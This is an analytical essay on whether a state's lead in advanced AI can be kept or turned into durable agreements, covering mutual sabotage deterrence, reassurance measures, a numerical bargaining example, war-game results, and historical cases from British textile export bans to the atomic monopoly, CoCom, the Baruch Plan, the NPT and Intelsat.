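Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI progress, unlike a nuclear launch, has no unmistakable moment, so a leader could advance in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states can agree on a threshold, and propose setting it at AI research carried out by a large fleet of AI systems without human involvement. They add that vague thresholds can work too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response,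 and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

The proposed threshold is hard to apply. By Anthropic's measure, AI did 26 percent of the company's research work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. A rival would have to decide whether 60 or 90 percent was close enough to full automation, and would need a spy or an inspector to learn the figure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

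A state with poor information about a rival's AI progress may attack too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but say it is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They also report David Abecassis's objection that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections put the time needed at months to years.

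#### Whether an attack would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Both sides can be right, because an attack that delays the leader by six months cancels a six-month lead even if the leader later recovers.

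The attacker also has to survive the response. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

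#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In their 2025 assessment of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question whether a leader would give in even to a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state loses about as much by stopping a programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. That is true if the rival demands a complete stop. But if the rival objects only to fully automated research, the leader can give that up and keep everything else. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend this narrower kind of threat.

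MAIM also conflicts with the security measures that supporters of dominance want, because measures that protect a laboratory from Chinese theft also protect it from Chinese sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose the opposite approach, making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disruption to American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

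States already have the means and a motive for sabotage, so a leader should expect some. It is much less certain that mutual sabotage would become a stable deterrent. Even if it did, that would count against dominance as a strategy, because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop anyone from achieving dominance.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy another state's independence, which they call "trampling". The aim is to make America's lead less frightening without giving it up.

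Talk alone is weak evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive government would say the same things. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from trampling. Since the gains from world domination could be enormous, ordinary damage to a country's reputation would not be a large enough penalty.

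A leading state can't reassure its rivals by making a costly gesture in advance. In other disputes, a state can prove that it is serious by spending money that a bluffer would not spend. Here, an aggressive government would willingly spend the same amount to avoid a preventive attack, then dominate its rivals once it was strong enough.

Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election. American chip policy has changed direction about once a year, so Beijing has good reason to doubt that an assurance from one administration would bind the next.

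Patell and Guest discuss some measures that Washington could start on soon and others that need technology nobody has yet.

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Models would refuse to help with trampling | Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably |
| Give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | More people would have to agree to an attack | Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival |
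| Keep many American chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The United States might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | They would be useless for a first strike | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Disable important American systems automatically after a first strike | An attack would hurt the attacker | A false alarm could be disastrous |

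The measures that would reassure a rival most are the least realistic. Patell and Guest themselves think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much of its sovereignty. A rival would also want proof that there were no secret data centres with unrestricted models, and providing it might require intrusive tracking of chips across the United States.

Their case is stronger when the rival is uncertain. Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that it would use one against them. Modest measures might then lower their fear enough to prevent an attack. These measures would also need to last only until China caught up. But they would work poorly alongside official calls for unchallenged dominance, since Beijing would have to decide which message to believe.

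### Ikenberry's case for accepting limits

Reassurance may be easier as part of a bargain that gives the leader something in return. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry studies the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The strongest winner of such a war knows its advantage will probably shrink. It can dominate other states, leave them to themselves, or try to build an order they will accept.

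Ikenberry argues that the third choice can serve the leading state best. The leader gives up some immediate gains and limits its power by joining institutions, following their rules and giving weaker states a say. In return, the weaker states accept rules that suit the leader and will still apply after its power has declined. They also gain some protection against domination and abandonment.

Ikenberry thinks democracies have an advantage in making such bargains because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see policy changes coming. After 1945 the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and the new economic institutions.

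This is the best theoretical support for the view that democracies should use a temporary lead in AI to build institutions, but it applies less well to China. The states that joined the American-led order after 1945 were mostly allies that feared the Soviet Union, which stayed out of that order. Realist critics, such as Randall Schweller, attribute Western cooperation more to the Soviet threat than to the institutions. The theory therefore supports an agreement among democracies more strongly than one with their main rival.

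### A worked example of when to sign

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of American or Chinese power. Two states will divide the benefits of AI every year for ten years. The leader's bargaining share is the part it could expect to win in a conflict, before subtracting its losses from the conflict itself. That share is 0.8 for the first three years and 0.55 for the other seven. Each side would lose 0.1 a year from a conflict.

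Over the ten years, the leader's average share is (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.55) / 10 = 0.625. The leader should accept any settlement that gives it at least 0.625 − 0.1 = 0.525 a year. The follower should concede up to 0.625 + 0.1 = 0.725, because a conflict would leave it no better off. The table also shows what happens if they wait three years and if the leader's share rises to 0.95 instead of falling.

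| Forecast for the leader's share | Date of settlement | Leader's average share from then on | Settlements both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.55 | Now | 0.625 | 0.525–0.725 |
| Falls to 0.55 | After three years | 0.55 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Rises to 0.95 | Now | 0.905 | 0.805–1 |
| Rises to 0.95 | After three years | 0.95 | 0.85–1 |

If the leader's share will fall, it gets better yearly terms by signing now than by signing later. If its share will rise, waiting raises the minimum it would accept from 0.805 to 0.85. Whether the leader should sign now or wait therefore depends on the forecast, and model tests since 2025 show no steady trend in either direction.

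#### Terms that outlast the lead

A leader whose share will fall could demand 0.7 now, and the follower would accept. But after three years, the follower could get 0.35 from a conflict (0.45 minus 0.1) and only 0.3 a year under the agreement, so it would have reason to break the agreement. Both sides would accept a settlement between 0.525 and 0.65 now, and would still accept it after the shift. A leader that wants a durable institution should therefore ask for less than it could get, much as Ikenberry recommends.

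#### Why a rising rival might sign

The ranges in the table assume that the alternative to a settlement is conflict. If the follower can instead wait in peace, it gets 0.2 a year for three years and 0.45 a year for seven, an average of 0.375. A settlement that gives the leader 0.625 also leaves the follower with 0.375. The follower would refuse any less and the leader would refuse to give it any more, so the range shrinks to a single point.

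A rising rival therefore needs a reason not to wait, such as a risk that the race itself will harm both sides through accidents or a loss of control. If the rival thinks there is an even chance of conflict while it waits, the value of waiting falls to 0.325, and the rival would concede up to 0.675 to the leader.

The follower may also want the benefits sooner. Under the settlement at 0.625, it gets 0.375 in the first three years instead of 0.2, perhaps as access to chips or trade. It may sign as insurance because it is unsure that it will catch up. But it has to trust the leader to accept 0.625 during the years when the leader could demand 0.8.

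The two sides may also disagree about the future. Suppose the leader expects its share to rise to 0.95, while the follower expects the leader's share to fall to 0.55. The leader will accept no less than 0.805 and the follower will concede no more than 0.725, so they can't agree, even though each is acting sensibly on its own forecast.

This may resemble the present situation. Anthropic expects tighter controls to widen the American lead to 12 to 24 months, while Beijing has turned away American chips to build up its own industry, as a government might if it expected to catch up. The Soviet Union, which was behind on the atomic bomb but expected to build one, rejected the American Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Measurements that both sides trust could bring their forecasts closer, but in the race model the same information can make a close race more dangerous.

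#### Bargaining from a large lead

Anthropic expects Beijing to concede more on safety and trade when China is well behind. The example supports this only if the lead lasts. If the leader's share in the first three years were 0.9 instead of 0.8, its average over ten years would rise only from 0.625 to 0.655. An advantage that lasts three years adds little to a ten-year settlement because the follower knows when the advantage will end.

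Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further and proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology because it would have no other way to avoid defeat.

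The commitment problem is worst at that moment because China would have the most to lose by waiting and the least reason to believe a promise of non-interference. The United States would also have little reason to offer generous terms just as its position was improving. Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this danger, since he wants the offer to prevent a last attempt at sabotage, but China could attack before the offer came.

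If an agreement takes two years to negotiate and the lead lasts three, the leader has to start within the first year to finish while it is still ahead. The American and Chinese governments agreed to their current round of AI talks in September 2026. A leader could use those talks to prepare terms while keeping its chip controls in place, so it wouldn't have to choose immediately between bargaining and staying ahead.

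### Simulation games

Bargaining theories assume that each government calculates well and acts as a single decision-maker. Simulation games have people play the role of leaders and show how they behave when hurried, confused or suspicious.

#### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Researchers first developed the game at Oxford and Cambridge.

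Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

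Most players came from groups already interested in AI, including companies, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players with expert knowledge. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

Several patterns recurred:

- Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority themselves.
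- American companies sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one.
- Players stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every game.
- In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from completing or deploying the most advanced AI.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, so there was no single winner.
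- Disruption to the chip supply slowed AI down without stopping it, and made conflict more likely.

Bargains at the end of the game usually failed because the teams ran out of time, or signed a hasty agreement and broke it in the last few minutes. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built up trust over several game years and agreed on strict verification. This fits the commitment problem and counts against a plan to negotiate only when victory is near.

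The facilitators' opinions changed too. They became more worried about war and came to think it was critical to have an agreement that protects the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if such an agreement was already in place.

#### RAND's exercises

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a RAND exercise in which all the participants advise the American president. The participants first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed the threshold to AGI and asks the government for help.

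The participants disagreed mainly about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured more aggressive measures, even ones that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. As in the numerical example, the advice depended on the forecast. Nobody played China, so the exercise shows only how Americans might respond to a rival.

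#### How much the games can prove

The games show that certain outcomes are plausible, but not how likely they are. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design it, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the report. Written records cover only 17 of the 43 games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say in how many games the runner-up attacked.

The rules also produce some of the results. The designers made companies develop AI faster than governments could respond unless the governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly an assumption. Betrayal is also easier in a game that ends after a few hours, because players don't have to live with the consequences afterward. Players who worry about AI disasters may expect one and act accordingly.

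A better test would run one scenario many times and randomly give the leader a lead of three or 18 months. The organisers would fix the rules in advance, recruit former Chinese and American officials, and count how often the follower attacked, raced or signed an agreement. The results could show whether a larger lead makes players more willing to bargain, but not how either government would behave when its survival seemed to be at risk.

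## Historical cases: how long technological leads lasted and what leaders built with them

Unlike players in a simulation game, who can break an agreement in the last few minutes and go home, governments that held real technological leads had to live with the results. Britain once led in textile machinery, the United States in atomic weapons, and the Western allies in much of the technology that the Soviet Union wanted. Historians can say roughly how long people expected each lead to last, how long it lasted, how it narrowed, and what the leader built in the meantime.

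### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, a type of knitting machine. An act of 1718 made it illegal to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. After inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, Parliament extended the bans to the new textile machines, and later to equipment for making paper, glass and pottery.

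British manufacturers didn't expect to keep their cotton-spinning machines to themselves for long. In 1786 Joseph Smith and Robert Peel said it was impossible to know how soon foreigners would obtain them, but that British experience in using them would still be a decisive advantage. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2014) quotes this forecast, which was largely right. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in 1767, and one had reached France by 1771. Yet in 1803 machine-spun yarn still cost twice as much in France as in Britain, although the two countries had spun about the same amount of cotton half a century earlier.

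France was well informed about British machinery. Its government sent spies, paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers in machine building and put hundreds of English-style machines into operation between 1786 and 1789. According to Juhász, the British bans still kept most French firms from getting the practical skill that comes from working with the machines. This is the best evidence that the bans slowed a rival down. But she attributes the French delay mainly to British yarn being so cheap that few French firms could afford to learn how to compete with it.

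Napoleon accidentally tested this explanation when he tried to keep British goods out of Europe. His blockade worked much better in the north than in the south, so northern France got far more protection from British competition than southern France. Juhász found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and that firms in regions with more capacity were more productive 30 years later. Losing access to British goods therefore helped French industry grow, and critics of today's chip controls fear a similar effect. But France already had spinners, weavers and customers for cotton, and Juhász warns that protection may achieve little where such conditions are missing.

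#### How the machines got out

Skilled emigrants carried much of the technology. Samuel Slater left England for America in 1789 having memorized the design of a spinning mill, and within a few years he had helped build a working one in Rhode Island. Jeremy, in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, concludes that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on such migrants. By the early nineteenth century, American inventions were also reaching Europe.

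Smugglers took machines out of Britain. Hansard's *Exportation of machinery* reproduces a pamphlet by British machine-makers that a Manchester member of Parliament read to the House of Commons in 1841. According to the pamphlet, smugglers charged an average of 25 percent of the machines' value to take out everything a cotton mill needed, and 40 to 50 percent for bulky items. One exporter boasted of shipping 500 "spiral cutters", which trimmed woollen cloth, by calling them chaff cutters. An applicant for an export licence told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours whether or not he got one.

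The machine-makers wanted to export freely, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But a senior customs official had called the law ineffective in 1824 and still thought so in 1841. Jeremy's earlier study, *Damming the Flood* (1977), also finds that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, and officials licensed more and more machines for export. Legal exports rose from about £60,000 in 1831 to £387,000 in 1840. In August 1843 William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, persuaded the Commons to end the remaining restrictions. Hansard preserves his estimate of how little they still achieved:

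1. Foreign manufacturers paid 20 to 30 percent more than British ones for machines of equal quality.
2. If they could buy British machines legally, they would still have to pay for carriage and import duty, so they would save only 5 to 10 percent.
3. Machinery accounted for at most 5 percent of the cost of the finished goods. The ban therefore raised foreign manufacturers' costs by no more than a quarter to a half of one percent.

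Gladstone weighed this small benefit against the loss of business to Belgium, whose machinery exports had grown from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. The ban also hurt Britain diplomatically. A former British trade negotiator recalled a French counterpart telling him how hard it was to persuade the French that Britain wanted fair terms while it kept the ban. One opponent of repeal, Charles Hindley, replied that the government could have enforced the law by making manufacturers register every machine. Officials never tried this, so weak enforcement may explain part of the ban's failure.

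#### What Britain built with its lead

Britain used its lead to build an industry that supplied half of its merchandise exports by 1831, but it built no institution with its rivals. After repeal, it remained the main seller of the technology. British firms supplied nearly 90 percent of the world trade in cotton-spinning machinery between 1878 and 1933 (Wright 2010, *National Leadership and Competing Technological Paradigms*).

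British industry stayed ahead for decades after foreigners had obtained its machines. But British machine-makers also equipped the foreign competitors of British mills. In 1929 Platt Brothers, Lancashire's best-known machine-maker, bought the rights to a Japanese loom, and in the 1930s Japan overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build one. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that a determined country could do it in about five. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) collects the official intelligence forecasts, which began fairly close to the truth and then became less accurate.

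| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | American intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

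The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The monopoly had lasted four years. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast in a paper written three days before President Truman announced the test.

#### Why the forecasts were wrong

American analysts believed that uranium was the bottleneck for the Soviet atomic project. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The American and British governments had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted sales of equipment. According to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA had learned that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the project's progress in the summer of 1947.

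Better evidence came from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. He or she reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, six to ten times as much as the United States produced in a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make about 60 tons of the metal a month. CIA analysts noticed that this was far more than the estimated Soviet ore reserves could support. They trusted the estimate, which came from prewar surveys, and concluded that the programme must be going badly. In fact, the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

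The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would take as long over each step as the Americans had. This ignored what followers learn from a leader's success. The Soviets already knew that a bomb would work, which American scientists had to discover for themselves.

#### How much espionage helped

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. As late as July 1950, several months after a British court convicted Fuchs, American analysts still denied that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the American bomb project.

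In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. The CIA's preferred date of mid-1953 would still have been about two years too late, so theft explains only part of the error. The rest came from uranium the analysts had not found and from the ability of Soviet and captured German scientists.

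The next American lead, in thermonuclear weapons, was shorter. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians on the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, which came only nine months after the first American one. Those nine months understate the American lead because the Soviet device used a more limited design. The Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States.

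#### What the monopoly achieved

By 1949 the United States had about 170 atomic bombs, and that April it founded NATO with its allies. But it had not been able to dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which installed communist governments across eastern Europe during the American nuclear monopoly and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The bomb may have deterred something worse, such as an invasion of western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin planned one.

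The nuclear monopoly was also limited, because the United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947. Even so, sole possession of the most powerful weapon yet made did not give it a decisive strategic advantage over a large country with a strong army.

### CoCom and the technology embargo

In late 1949 the United States and its European allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members, eventually 17, met in Paris, decided unanimously and enforced their decisions through their own laws. Steury dates CoCom's restrictions on uranium equipment to April 1946, before the committee existed, so he probably means earlier national controls. In March 1948 American analysts assumed that those controls were working, which was one reason they underestimated the Soviet bomb programme.

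CoCom's members wanted to delay Soviet military progress for as long as they could, and they did not forecast when their lead would end. The clearest sign of delay is in computing. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965. Soviet leaders later decided to copy the design, and the first copies appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

East Germany had similar trouble with microchips. In 1988 it displayed a one-megabit memory chip but could not mass-produce it cheaply. The following year its chief economic planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that the country's microelectronics cost several times as much as the world's best producers charged and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

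The embargo cannot have caused all of these delays. Soviet factories had little reason to innovate, and copying IBM ensured that the Soviets would stay behind it. CoCom probably made the Soviet lag longer, but nobody knows by how much because, as with the American chip controls, there is no comparable country that developed without the restrictions.

The evidence of leakage is more specific:

- In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents describing a large Soviet programme to collect Western technology.
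- The CIA estimated in 1985 that such acquisitions had helped to reduce the Western lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six years. The agency wanted tighter controls, so this may be a generous estimate of what theft achieved.
- Between 1982 and 1984 Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied their controls. The exporters described the machines as simpler models that CoCom allowed. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although some submarines had become quieter before the machines were in use.

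Allies also disagreed about how strict to be. In the 1950s CoCom's members restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. British companies were losing business, and in 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions despite American objections. Most of the other members did the same, but the allies stayed in CoCom.

CoCom lasted 44 years, longer than any plausible lead in AI. But it existed to keep technology from a shared enemy, and its members dissolved it in March 1994, after that enemy disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and lets each member decide for itself what to sell.

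### The Baruch Plan: an offer made during the monopoly

The United States tried to exchange its atomic monopoly for international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published the original plan in March 1946. The committee thought inspectors alone could not be trusted to catch cheating, because peaceful and military programmes use the same materials and similar plants. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself.

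The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as the first formal American proposal for the international control of nuclear energy. Under the plan:

- An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities and license the rest.
- Its inspectors would have access to every country.
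- No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile after the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss how to check compliance. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued without success until 1949.

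The order of the steps exposed one side or the other to cheating. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to make one. Neither government could make its later promises credible, which is an example of the commitment problem.

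Stalin also had reason to refuse because he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and expected it to succeed, so accepting the plan meant giving up a weapon he would soon have. American actions did not help either. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the talks. In August Congress banned sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952.

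The case counts against the view that a leader should bargain early. The United States made its offer ten months after the war, with more than three years of its monopoly left, and the offer still failed. A fairer sequence might have made it more attractive, but the Soviet archives give little reason to think Stalin would have accepted any version that denied him the bomb.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

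The institutions that do limit nuclear weapons came later and attempted less. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, eight years after the American monopoly ended. Its Statute directs it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to check that countries do not use the material and equipment it safeguards for military purposes. Baruch had wanted an international agency to own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants, but the IAEA does not own them.

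The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. By then Britain, France and China also had the bomb. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons under Article II and accept IAEA safeguards under Article III. In return, Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

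The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible because the United States and the Soviet Union both feared that many more countries would get nuclear weapons. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. Neither superpower expected to disarm the other, and each could sign without giving up its own arsenal or trusting the other to do so. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts.

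The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked well for an international agreement. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine have them. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies such as West Germany and Japan that they did not need a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But the treaty has survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its two main sponsors, so it counts as a durable institution.

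Amodei uses Atoms for Peace as a model for offering technology as a reward, but its history complicates that idea. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. A leader that shares a general technology to win friends may also help them build what it wanted to keep from spreading.

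### Intelsat: sharing a lead with allies

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) is the best example of a leader building an institution while it was ahead and then letting its power in it decline. In the early 1960s only the United States could build communications satellites and put them into the high orbits where they are most useful. In August 1964 it joined other Western countries in creating a jointly owned satellite system, though it could have built its own and charged foreigners to use it.

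Members paid for the system and voted in proportion to their expected use. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61 percent of the votes and managed the system. Under the interim agreement, new members could not reduce the American share below 50.6 percent. But important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the votes, so the United States could block any decision but could not make an important one alone.

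The founders called these terms interim and promised to negotiate permanent ones. Other countries used those talks to weaken American control. The permanent agreement, which entered into force in 1973, capped each member's vote at 40 percent and replaced Comsat as manager in stages. Each member's vote still depended on how much it used the system, so the American share kept falling as other countries sent more traffic, reaching about a quarter by the early 1980s.

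In return, the United States shared the cost with its partners, American companies won much of the work, and Intelsat had near-global coverage by July 1969, in time to broadcast the first moon landing. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) calls Intelsat proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. The organisation outlasted the American lead that had made it possible, and its members did not privatise it until 2001.

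American dominance still encouraged a competitor. When France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites, the United States insisted that they not compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket. The resulting rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and was launching Intelsat satellites within a few years.

Intelsat also succeeded mainly among friendly countries. The Soviet Union set up a separate system, Intersputnik, in 1971 and did not join Intelsat until 1991. China joined in 1977, after its relations with the United States had improved. The stakes were lower than with atomic weapons, because no member had to fear that a partner would destroy it with a communications satellite. Members also gained whenever another country joined, since they could then call more places. Frontier AI is less like this, because access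 to a powerful model may help a rival to attack.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Historians remember these cases because something dramatic happened, and people who write about AI choose them knowing how each one ended. There are too few cases to calculate how often leads last or institutions succeed, but they can show that an outcome is possible and suggest why it happened.

AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that make a lead harder to keep in some respects and easier in others. A thief can copy a model's weights in minutes, while a smuggler had to hide each spinning machine on a ship. But a foreign workshop that obtained one spinning machine could use it as a pattern for more. A company can't use an Nvidia chip that way, and it needs new chips every few years to stay near the frontier. CyberScoop similarly describes data and algorithms as essentially impossible to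 control, but says only a handful of companies can make the necessary chips.

A government that controls chips therefore gets repeated chances to enforce its rules. It may also enforce them better than Britain did. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short blog post based on Jeremy's research, points out that British exporters could buy insurance against seizure, while many foreign companies now obey American rules because they fear the penalties. This is a reason not to treat Britain's failure as proof that chip controls must fail.

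A country needs only a modest number of nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the Soviet Union could largely cancel the American advantage while it still had far fewer. In some uses of AI, extra capability also adds little beyond a certain point, but in others a country with more compute may keep its advantage for much longer. The world had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima before governments discussed the Baruch Plan. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may give no such demonstration before governments try to control them.

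#### Lessons for keeping the lead

Supporters of dominance can cite CoCom and the end of the Cold War, and Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" rests on that history. The West kept its lead in computing for four decades, so not every technological lead disappears quickly. But the Soviet economy was failing for its own reasons, and China's is much stronger and more closely tied to the rest of the world. The lead in computing also never let the West dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear weapons.

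Critics of dominance prefer the examples of Britain and the atomic monopoly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* contrasts a Britain anxious to protect its position with an America that simply wanted to compete and build. The cases support the critics' warning that followers find unexpected ways to catch up. Steury's history adds that a government can mistake its controls on a follower's supplies for evidence that the follower is stuck. But a country can keep its lead after losing a secret, as British industry did long after its machines had spread.

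Those who want to sell American chips to China can cite evidence Gladstone received that exports can discourage a foreign industry. The Belgian minister told him that Belgium's machine-makers were losing business because Britain had relaxed some of its bans on exporting machinery, and British machine-makers passed on a report that Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery for the same reason. This evidence is less relevant to security. Gladstone told the Commons that the sale of spinning machines raised no question of national policy, whereas the sale of advanced AI chips clearly does.

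#### Lessons for building institutions

People have drawn different conclusions from the Baruch Plan's failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes it to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but argues that the later SALT agreements on nuclear arms showed that bitter rivals can cooperate. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The nuclear case supports both views, since the superpowers would not give up the bomb but did agree to limit the number and spread of nuclear weapons.

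*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that is right, an agreement to stop other countries or criminals from acquiring dangerous AI has better precedents than an American-Chinese agreement to stop developing it.

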